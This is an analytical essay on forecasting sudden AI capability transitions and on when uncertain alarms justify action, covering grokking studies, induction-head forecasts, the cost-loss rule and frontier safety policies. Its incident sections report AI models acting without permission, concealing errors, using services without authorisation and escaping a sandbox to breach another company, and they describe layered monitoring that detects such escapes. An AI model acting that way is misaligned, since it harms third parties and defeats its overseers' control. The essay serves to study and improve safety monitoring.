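Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms alongside lead times. They chose 100 training questions and recorded the probability the network gave to each correct answer every two steps. They then fitted a linear rule for how the distribution of these probabilities changed within each window of several hundred steps. The residual, which is the part of the change that the rule can't reproduce, should be low while the network changes regularly and high while it reorganises.

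The main alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. This rule was fixed without tuning it on the test runs, which used new random seeds. Five of the 17 test runs grokked.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One window above 5 times baseline | 5 | 11 |
| Two windows in a row above 10 times | 4 | 6 |
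| One window above 20 times baseline | 2 | 3 |

Excluding one late alarm, the main rule raised ten alarms, and four were followed by grokking, a predictive value of 40%. The base rate was 29%, so an alarm was fairly weak evidence that grokking would follow. The median lead time was 1,068 steps for the four successful alarms, but it falls to 574 if we include the late one. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are very wide, from 28% to 99% for sensitivity and from 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate.

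The AUC was much better, at 0.93, so the residual ranked the runs well, and another cutoff might have given fewer errors. But that cutoff is hard to know beforehand. When Wang and colleagues applied their main rule to 16 runs with older seeds, it raised no alarms, so it missed all five runs that grokked.

Some of the false alarms may have been correct but very early. Wang and colleagues stopped training at 6,000 steps, and they note that some networks without weight decay generalise only after more than 500,000. But a warning would be hard to use if generalisation could come at step 5,000 or step 500,000.

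The total size of the weights, a simpler measurement, separated the two groups better, with an AUC of 0.98 over whole runs compared with 0.41 for the highest residual in each run. Weight size probably did well because weight decay both shrinks the weights and largely determines whether a network groks within the limit, so weight size may just reflect the weight-decay setting. But it was no use for timing. When Wang and colleagues set both signals to the same false-alarm rate on the older runs, weight size raised no alarms in the new ones, while the residual flagged three of four grokking runs, with a median lead time of 274 steps.

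They also changed the networks' weights by about 1% and tracked accuracy over the next 1,000 steps, comparing it with an undisturbed run. This is the closest any of these studies came to measuring recovery. The average accuracy gap was 9.0 percentage points when the change was made while the residual was high, and 2.9 when it was made while the residual was low. In this small sample, the networks were clearly more fragile in the high-residual periods. But a larger average gap could come from either slower recovery or a larger initial drop, so it isn't direct evidence of slowing down.

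### Forecasts written down in advance

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used much stricter rules. Each forecaster could raise only one alarm per run and could give a false alarm in at most 5% of the runs without a transition. Howe chose the cutoffs on one set of runs and scored them on another. Howe also pre-registered the tests, recording the predictions and the conditions for failure before the results. The record is in Howe's own public code repository, not with an independent registry.

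The work began with 466 existing grokking runs on two tasks, modular arithmetic and recognising handwritten digits. On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before grokking. In a pre-registered test on new runs, the median warning was 18,000 steps. These lead times are long enough to be useful, and the forecaster raised few false alarms.

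The warnings depended on the training method staying the same. In some runs, interventions held the size of the weights at a chosen level. The forecaster had used weight size to rule out false alarms, so most of its warnings disappeared in these runs. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms.

On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit. Some networks had built the relevant internal structure but were blocked from generalising, and these showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking. A researcher who examined only successful networks would miss this problem.

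Another probe, which needed no labelled examples, at first gave 34,200 steps of warning. It then failed its pre-registered confirmation test, raising false alarms in new runs. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting which intervention a run had received, not whether grokking was coming. Without that test, the 34,200-step warning would probably have been the study's most striking result.

### An ability with a known forerunner

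Howe then tested small language models on an ability called induction. If a text contains "Ada Byron" and later "Ada", a model with this ability predicts "Byron". The model needs one component, called a previous-token head, that records which token (piece of text) came before each token, and another that uses this record to find the earlier match. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had described both components in 2022. Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as a warning that induction was coming.

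In 30 networks with identical settings and different seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier. Howe treated its formation as the alarm and forecast induction 975 steps later, which was accurate to within about 150 steps in all 15 runs held back for testing. Always predicting the middle of the range could give an error of up to 875 steps. Unlike the Dyck alarms at step 200, this alarm distinguished early transitions from late ones.

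A rule based on the model's overall error ranked the runs equally well, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. The rule was detecting induction as it appeared. A high correlation between alarm times and transition times therefore doesn't by itself make a forecast useful, and Howe recommends always reporting the lead time with the correlation.

Howe froze the rule and tested it first on a wider network with less repetition in its training text, then on a different artificial language. The predicted interval contained the transition in all 10 runs of the first test and 9 of 10 runs of the second. The rule raised no false alarms in six control runs, where Howe had removed the repeated passages from the training text, so induction would not have helped the network predict it.

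The rule worked in these controls partly because the previous-token head had no use apart from induction. Howe then built a language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. The head formed in all ten control runs, and the rule gave a false alarm in each. A combined rule, specified in advance, also required early signs of copying. It gave no false alarms in the controls and a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that did learn induction.

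Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the rule raised no false alarms in 33 controls. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so it doesn't establish that the rate is below 5%. Some controls were also easy, such as single-layer networks, which can't form this kind of induction.

The fixed interval of 975 steps failed when Howe changed the pace of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the induction transition 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the transition. The new rule multiplies the alarm step by 1.11 and 1.36 to get a range, so an alarm at step 5,000 predicts a transition between steps 5,550 and 6,800. Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, but then tested it on five new runs at another learning rate, and all five transitions fell within the predicted range.

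This is the strongest evidence so far that researchers can forecast a sudden change during training, but it comes from one researcher and covers one ability, mostly in two-layer networks and artificial languages. Howe also examined seven public sets of saved models from three families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. The previous-token head came before induction in all three. But public sets usually include one run per configuration, and the saved models are too far apart in training to test precise forecasts. In OLMo-2, the head was present after 1 billion tokens of training, and the next relevant evidence, at 21 billion, showed induction already present.

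Howe's method is also quite different from critical slowing down because it relies on knowing which component must form first. That makes the warning more specific, but it means the method can't reveal an ability whose parts nobody has identified.

### Abilities that appear with model size

People often use "emergence" in a different sense, to mean an ability that small models lack and larger ones have. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples from published tests in which scores stayed near chance for smaller models and then rose sharply. They could recognise these cases only after the jump. This is hindsight selection again, because a list of jumps leaves out tests on which scores stayed flat or improved steadily. Without those tests, readers can't use the list to estimate how likely a flat curve is to jump.

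Some jumps also come from how researchers score the test. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023). Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. The model earns a point only if all ten are right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
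|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily on individual digits, but its score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Counting correct digits would have shown the progress all along. The jump doesn't imply that the model changed abruptly, but it can still matter, since a person who needs the right answer gets little benefit from seven correct digits.

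The argument doesn't explain every jump. In the Pythia models, Howe measured induction with a continuous score, the advantage the model gained from having seen a passage before. This advantage rose from 0.02 to 9.7 nats between about 1.1 billion and 2.1 billion training tokens. Nats are logarithmic, so 9.7 nats correspond to a probability about 16,000 times as high. Partial credit wouldn't make this increase gradual, although more frequent measurements would show more of it.

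If a jump does come from the scoring, a finer measure makes it easier to forecast. An analyst could extend the trend in accuracy on individual digits and then calculate the chance of a fully correct answer, though small errors grow in that calculation. If the forecast accuracy for each digit is 90%, give or take three percentage points, the forecast for a whole ten-digit answer ranges from 25% to 48%.

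Researchers can also look for rare successes by giving a model many more attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test with 100 attempts, but 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes. Shengding Hu and colleagues used this kind of repeated sampling in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024). This method can reveal progress that an ordinary test would score as zero, provided that the small model succeeds at least occasionally and its answers are easy to check.

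In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine gave small models extra training on the task, which makes the jump in performance appear in smaller models. They varied the amount of extra training to estimate where the jump would appear without any. In some cases, they could predict the result for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This could give useful warning to a developer planning a slightly larger model, but the developer must already know which ability to test and have examples to train on.

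*Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (2025), by Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox, predicts when induction will appear from the training settings and simple statistics of the text. According to Howe, the formula gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why induction appears earlier with one seed than with another. It does fit the Pythia models, which share their main settings and all acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens. For a company that will train a large model only once, a forecast made before training may be more useful than one that corrects for the seed. Howe's 2026 work adds a way to update such a forecast during the run.

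These methods extrapolate one network's results from those of others and don't measure any network's recovery. They can work very well if the larger model continues the pattern of the smaller ones. A new training method could break that pattern, much as Howe's interventions broke the digit forecaster.

### What frontier models would require

Howe's method can work on a frontier model only if the ability has a precursor that researchers can recognise in the network. Induction is unusually well understood. Most abilities that worry developers, such as carrying out a cyberattack, probably combine many skills, and Howe acknowledges that most have no known precursor. Some of those skills might give useful warnings, but only if the full ability reliably follows them and they don't develop just as often for other reasons.

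Developers would also need controls, because a company usually trains its largest model only once and so has no set of runs from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. Howe suggests training models in which the ability can't develop, by removing the examples that teach it or limiting the network's design. This is feasible for small models. For a broad ability such as deception, it would be hard to know which examples to remove, and removing many of them could change the model in other ways.

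The relationship between alarm and transition would then have to hold at a much larger scale. Howe's 84% figure held across changes to small networks, but nobody knows why it takes that value. Fitted cutoffs did not transfer in either direction even between digit recognition and modular arithmetic. Wang and colleagues found that their residual was much weaker in a smaller network and that some larger networks also behaved differently. A company could test the rule on a series of increasingly large models before relying on it for the largest, but it would have to repeat the tests after any major change to the training method.

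Grokking may be a poor guide to frontier training. In these experiments, small networks memorise a limited set of examples, then keep training on it for thousands of steps before they generalise. Large language models see far more varied text and usually repeat much less of it. They may still learn some individual skills after a similar delay, but many skills will develop at overlapping times, and a signal calculated from the whole network could mix them.

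Measuring the commutator defect would also add computation. Each measurement requires four rounds of calculating errors and updates, and Xu took the median of five measurements. With batches as large as those used in training, doing this every 100 steps would add about 20% to the computation. Smaller batches or less frequent checks would reduce this, but would make the signal noisier or shorten the warning.

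Finally, the ability would have to appear during the part of training that the company monitors. Developers keep training a model on specific tasks after its initial training on text, and they can give the finished model new tools or more time to work. Either could push it past a capability threshold without changing the signals from the original run.

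## When is an alarm that may be false worth acting on?

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on if the response is a small burden compared with the harm it would prevent. Weather forecasters have a rule for deciding when to act. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* illustrates it with Aesop's fable, in which villagers stop responding to a shepherd boy after several false alarms and then lose their sheep.

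In a hypothetical example, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and an undisturbed wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each. Responding always costs $60, but it saves $600 if there is a wolf. The villagers should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if nearly nine in ten alarms are false.

In general, if a response costs C and would avert a loss of L, it pays to act when the probability p of the event satisfies:

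p × L > C, or p > C/L

This is the cost-loss rule. In the earlier example, 17% of alarms were true, so acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the loss averted is more than about six times the cost of acting. L includes only the loss that the response would prevent, so if the response works half the time, the whole loss has to be more than about twelve times the cost.

### Where to set the cutoff

The 17% is an average over all the alarms, including some that only just passed the cutoff. If responding to a true alarm averts a loss six times the cost of the response, responding to all 230 alarms in that example costs 230 units and averts losses of 240, a net gain of only 10. A stricter cutoff would give about 75 alarms, of which 26 are true. Responding to all of these would cost about 75 units and avert losses of 156, a net gain of about 81.

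The table gives the best cutoff for four ratios of averted loss to cost, again using the 5% base rate and assuming that the readings follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Averted loss divided by cost | Transitions caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 6 | 52% | 5% | 35% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 100 | 97% | 56% | 8% |

We can judge an alarm's error rates only if we know what people will do when it goes off. An alarm that is false 92% of the time and one that is right two times in three can therefore both be set correctly, for different decisions.

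Responding can be worthwhile even without an alarm if the cost is small enough relative to the loss it would prevent. With a base rate of 5%, always responding is better than never responding once the loss is more than 20 times the cost. The signal is then useful for showing when people can skip the response. At the original cutoff, 1.3% of the systems without an alarm still tip, so if the loss is more than 77 times the cost, people should respond to those too, and the signal no longer affects the decision. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, notes that a forecast is most valuable when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Here that means a loss of 20 times the cost, where the signal delivers 60% of the savings of a perfect forecast.

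### Irreversible losses and unknown odds

The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions. A beekeeper with 1,000 hives can lose a few and learn from the losses how good the alarm is, but an irreversible catastrophe gives no such feedback. The rule still works for a single decision in principle. But if the loss is a billion times the cost of responding, it means acting on a one-in-a-billion chance, and the answer depends on two numbers that nobody can measure. Responding may also carry a small chance of a very large loss, for instance if a careful company pauses and a careless one takes the lead, so arguments from tiny probabilities can support either choice.

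When the probability of a loss is uncertain, reducing the uncertainty can be better than acting on the average. Suppose safeguards cost 10 and would avert a loss of 100, and the chance of that loss is either 1% or 30%, with both equally likely. The average is 15.5%, so under the rule the company should install the safeguards. But a test that costs 2 and reveals the true probability would reduce the average total cost from 10 to 7.5, because the company would install the safeguards only if the chance were 30% and would otherwise accept the 1% risk. If the loss could happen during the test, the company can install the safeguards first and remove them if the test shows that the chance is 1%.

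The cost of acting is often easier to estimate than the loss it would avert. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation. If an alarm has a 17% chance of being true, monitoring at that cost is worthwhile when it would avert a loss of more than about 1.2 times the original computing bill, which a serious breach would easily exceed.

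However, the company pays for the monitoring and other people would bear much of the loss. If the company would bear a tenth of the damage, it needs a probability ten times as high as society does before acting is in its financial interest. This is probably the best argument for fixing the alarm level in advance, in a published policy or a law.

### Alarms below the threshold

In their policies, AI developers try to set alarms below the capability level that worries them. Google DeepMind (2024) defined Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached one. Google DeepMind (2025) added that it applies safety measures before a model reaches these levels. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has Tracked Capability Levels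 in some areas, including stealth and situational awareness.

The alarm should be set further below the threshold when models improve faster or the test is less precise. Suppose the threshold were a score on Epoch's index, which rises by about 15 points a year. A company that tests every three months could see a rise of nearly 4 points between tests. If a score can also be wrong by 3.5 points, the alarm has to go off about 7 points below the threshold, which is roughly six months early at the current pace.

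The other approach is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model is dangerous, rather than only when it has shown that it is. Suppose the threshold is a score of 100 and the test has a standard error of 3. At the 95% level, showing that a model is above the threshold takes a score of about 105, and ruling it out takes a score below 95. A model exactly at the threshold would trigger safeguards 5% of the time if the company had to show danger, and 95% of the time if it had to rule danger out. The drawback of having to rule danger out is that a model at 95, which is safe by this definition, would trigger safeguards half the time.

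### ChatGPT agent and the laboratory trial

OpenAI used the second approach in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run software for its user. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence the model had this ability.

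The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It was the best model at correcting faulty laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that required searching the literature, while its predecessor o3 averaged 1.5. Outside experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience. They expected that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could have delayed even a semi-experienced person by months.

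OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and that several small improvements could carry a model across it even if none looked important. This reasoning helps catch gradual change that comparing each model only with the last could miss. *Risky Business*, from the security think tank NTI, praised the decision to classify without definitive evidence. A few weeks later, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

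A randomised trial then tested something close to the definition. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%).

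The trial had too few successes to show that the alarm was false. There were nine in total, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

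The secondary results, by contrast, slightly favor the AI group. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A model fitted afterwards to all the tasks gave an estimated improvement of 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

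The main result is about 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference as it is if AI doubled the success rate, assuming for each hypothesis the baseline success rate that best fits the result. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should therefore lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 28%. If a doubling counts as meaningful help, the cost-loss rule would still favour safeguards whenever the averted loss is more than about four times their cost.

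The trial also addressed a different question from the one OpenAI faced. The list of models doesn't include ChatGPT agent, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks or so. The participants were mostly students working fixed hours, whereas the experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most worried about a resourceful novice who persists. Such people could be too rare to affect an average. On the other hand, real projects would be harder, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory and simplified some tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

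A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in this trial. It would also have to finish while the models it tested were still current. This trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February, when newer models were already in use.

### When acting hides the answer

If nobody uses ChatGPT agent to cause biological harm, that won't show whether the alarm was false. The model may have been unable to help, the safeguards may have stopped it, or nobody may have tried. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* said that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, meaning that the company's argument that the product was safe now depended on them. A year without such harm would therefore be evidence about the model and the safeguards together.

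The more transitions people prevent by responding to alarms, the less accurate a good signal can appear. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, there were 40 true alarms, 190 false ones and 10 missed transitions. If people responded to every alarm and prevented 90% of the transitions they were warned about, only 4 of the 230 alarms, or fewer than 2%, would precede a visible transition. Of the 14 transitions that still happened, 10 would have come without a warning, so the signal's sensitivity would appear to be 29% when it was really 80%.

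Researchers can avoid this by testing, in a controlled setting, cases in which nobody acts on the alarm. Ignoring an alarm would be unacceptable for a dangerous product in public use. In the laboratory trial, the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the results reflect what the models could contribute rather than how well the filters worked.

Alarms about ability are easier to check than alarms about harm. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met it. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without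 a person guiding each step. Safeguards on the released product could not have hidden this ability, because the company could test the model without them.

This looks like a hit, and it is better evidence than the absence of an attack would have been. But OpenAI raised the alarm, chose the further tests and judged the result. The company had some reason to avoid the designation, which requires stronger safeguards, though withdrawing such a public warning would also have been awkward. The alarm was also an early reading of an ability the model may already have had, not a forecast about a future model. One confirmed alarm is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. Companies would have to revisit every "cannot rule out" decision and publish the ones that turned out to be unnecessary. The biology designations from 2025 are still unresolved.

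### Incidents before a breach

Incidents can also raise an alarm. *بعد تصرفات غير متوقعة لنماذجها... أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات*, from the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, describes six that OpenAI disclosed from training and testing, in which models acted without permission, concealed errors or used online services in unauthorised ways. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases don't necessarily reflect how often its models behave this way, though the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 makes it tempting to see such events as precursors.

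Without that frequency, nobody can tell whether a similar incident before July should have stood out. Suppose a company's models cause an average of five minor incidents a week, each independent of the others. More than 99% of weeks would contain at least one, so almost any breach would have an apparent precursor the week before, even if the two were unrelated. To show that the incidents predict breaches, researchers would have to find that breaches follow bad weeks more often than quiet ones, which they can't do with a single breach.

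My guess would be no better than anyone's about the true rate, but the cost-loss rule shows what different rates would justify.

Suppose one incident in 200 leads to a breach, and an investigation would prevent it. Investigating every incident is then worthwhile if a breach would cost more than 200 times as much as an investigation. Spending a few hours of an engineer's time on each incident probably meets that test, but stopping all training for weeks after each one probably doesn't.

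Some incidents deserve a stronger response because they are steps toward the harm. Agents must escape their sandbox, the closed environment that contains them, before they can attack an outside company. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

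Thirty hours would have been enough time to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after the breach and tested it on a case it already knew, which is hindsight selection with a sample of one. Replaying thousands of ordinary runs would show how often the system raises false alarms. An incident in September is better evidence because nobody knew about it beforehand. The monitoring flagged a model only after it had reached the live internet during training, but it did so within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

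The monitoring works in layers, which should reduce false alarms. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents read the full record before deciding whether to involve a person. If each of the three layers independently passed on 90% of real problems and 10% of harmless cases, people would see 73% of the real problems and only 0.1% of the harmless cases. In practice, the layers examine the same behaviour, so they would share some mistakes.

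*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes collecting such evidence across companies, much as bank regulators watch for risks that affect many banks at once. Companies would publish incident counts, and an alarm would go off if, for example, the same kind of attack on safeguards worked at two or more of them within a reporting period. Pooling the data would help establish base rates. But companies use similar methods, so the same weakness will often appear at several of them. The proposal would need an estimate of how often that happens without leading to serious harm.

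### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The cost-loss rule assumes that people respond to the next alarm as readily as to the previous one. The best evidence on whether they do comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in regions where false alarms had been more common, after allowing for the tornadoes' strength and other factors. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put this increase at 29% to 40%. Casualties measure behaviour only indirectly, so they also asked people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. The odds that a person took any protective action were about 18% lower where the share of false alarms was ten percentage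 points higher.

The same survey only weakly supports the obvious explanation that people learn to distrust the warnings. People's impressions of how often false alarms happened had little connection with the actual rate in their county, and nearly two thirds rated false alarms as very rare. If residents didn't notice the false alarms, something else about those counties may explain the difference.

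*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. The actual share of warnings that were false didn't predict whether people took protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and also act more often. But about 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and the average share of false warnings was 87%, so the study had few places with reliable warnings for comparison.

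Given the casualty data, a modest cry-wolf effect seems more likely than none, but the evidence doesn't justify suppressing warnings to protect their credibility, which risks missing real events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes this trade-off, and Lim and colleagues note that as forecasters tried to reduce false alarms after 2012, they also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and gave less notice.

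Roulston and Smith calculated what a strong effect would imply. If the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning, a 30% cutoff gets a 30% response. If responding also costs almost nothing and all forecast probabilities are equally common, the benefit of a cutoff w is proportional to w(1 − w²). This is greatest at 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas under the ordinary rule the forecaster would warn at almost any probability.

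Raising the cutoff helps much less when the event is rare. Users who are very intolerant of false alarms respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give for rare events, so Roulston and Smith found savings below 5% in that case. Explaining the alarm may work better. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. A company that publishes its evidence and estimated probability at least lets people tell the two apart.

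### Warnings between rivals

Even a first warning can lack credibility if it comes from a rival. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, considers two AI companies that each have a private warning system. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A company may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

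For example, suppose a risk has a 10% chance of being real, and an honest company would warn about 80% of real risks and 20% of unreal ones. Its warning raises the probability to 31%. If there is an even chance that the company is manipulative and would issue a warning whether or not the risk is real, the same warning raises the probability to only 14%. A rival that acts only when the probability is at least 20% would respond in the first case but not in the second.

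In the ICML model, fear of losing the race leads companies to set their risk thresholds so high that even compelling warnings can fail to bring about joint action. Disclosing only the most alarming evidence can also backfire by reducing trust in whatever the companies share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently. This is a reason to give outside evaluators access to the evidence, and it makes heavily redacted findings, like those on Anthropic's acceleration, less useful as warnings to competitors.

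*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion about "warning shots", limited disasters that some people expect to make companies more cautious. In its model, the winner of the race takes nearly everything, so greater fear of catastrophe barely reduces the pressure to go first. If each company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a disaster can even speed up the race. A warning shot helps only if it changes the companies' incentives, for instance by leading governments to impose liability.

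Both papers derive these results from assumptions about what companies want, and real companies don't always behave that way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and accepting slower releases. A company in a race can therefore act alone on a warning, but these measures followed an actual breach that damaged another company and attracted public attention. They are weak evidence that a private statistical alarm would have had the same effect.

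### Canaries chosen by experts

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose using milestones, rather than fluctuations, as alarms. Experts first identify milestones that might lead to some major development in AI. They then draw a causal graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Milestones with arrows to many others become the canaries, or warning signs.

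Machine-learning researchers learn from their daily work where current methods fail, and each failure can become a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking them what human-level AI would require, because their work doesn't teach them that. Psychologists can also help by describing human abilities that machines lack. Surveys that ask only for dates don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

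Like Indications and Warning, canaries don't need a long record. They can also be informative when the milestone isn't reached, because if it really is necessary, the development can't happen without it. Suppose the development has a 5% chance of happening in some period, and the milestone would be reached in half of the cases where the development doesn't follow. Reaching the milestone raises the probability of the development only to about 10%, while not reaching it lowers the probability to zero. If there is a 10% chance that the development could bypass the milestone, not reaching it still lowers the probability to about 1%.

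Experts can draw the graph wrongly, and no error rates exist to show how often they do. Choosing milestones that support many other abilities makes the graph harder to get right, because such milestones are useful for many things besides the development they are meant to warn of. Howe's rule for forecasting induction failed in the same way when the early component had another use, but Howe could discover and fix this by training more networks. Experts who choose canaries for society can't rerun history, so their alarms are better reasons for modest responses, such as closer testing and public debate, than for a disruptive halt.
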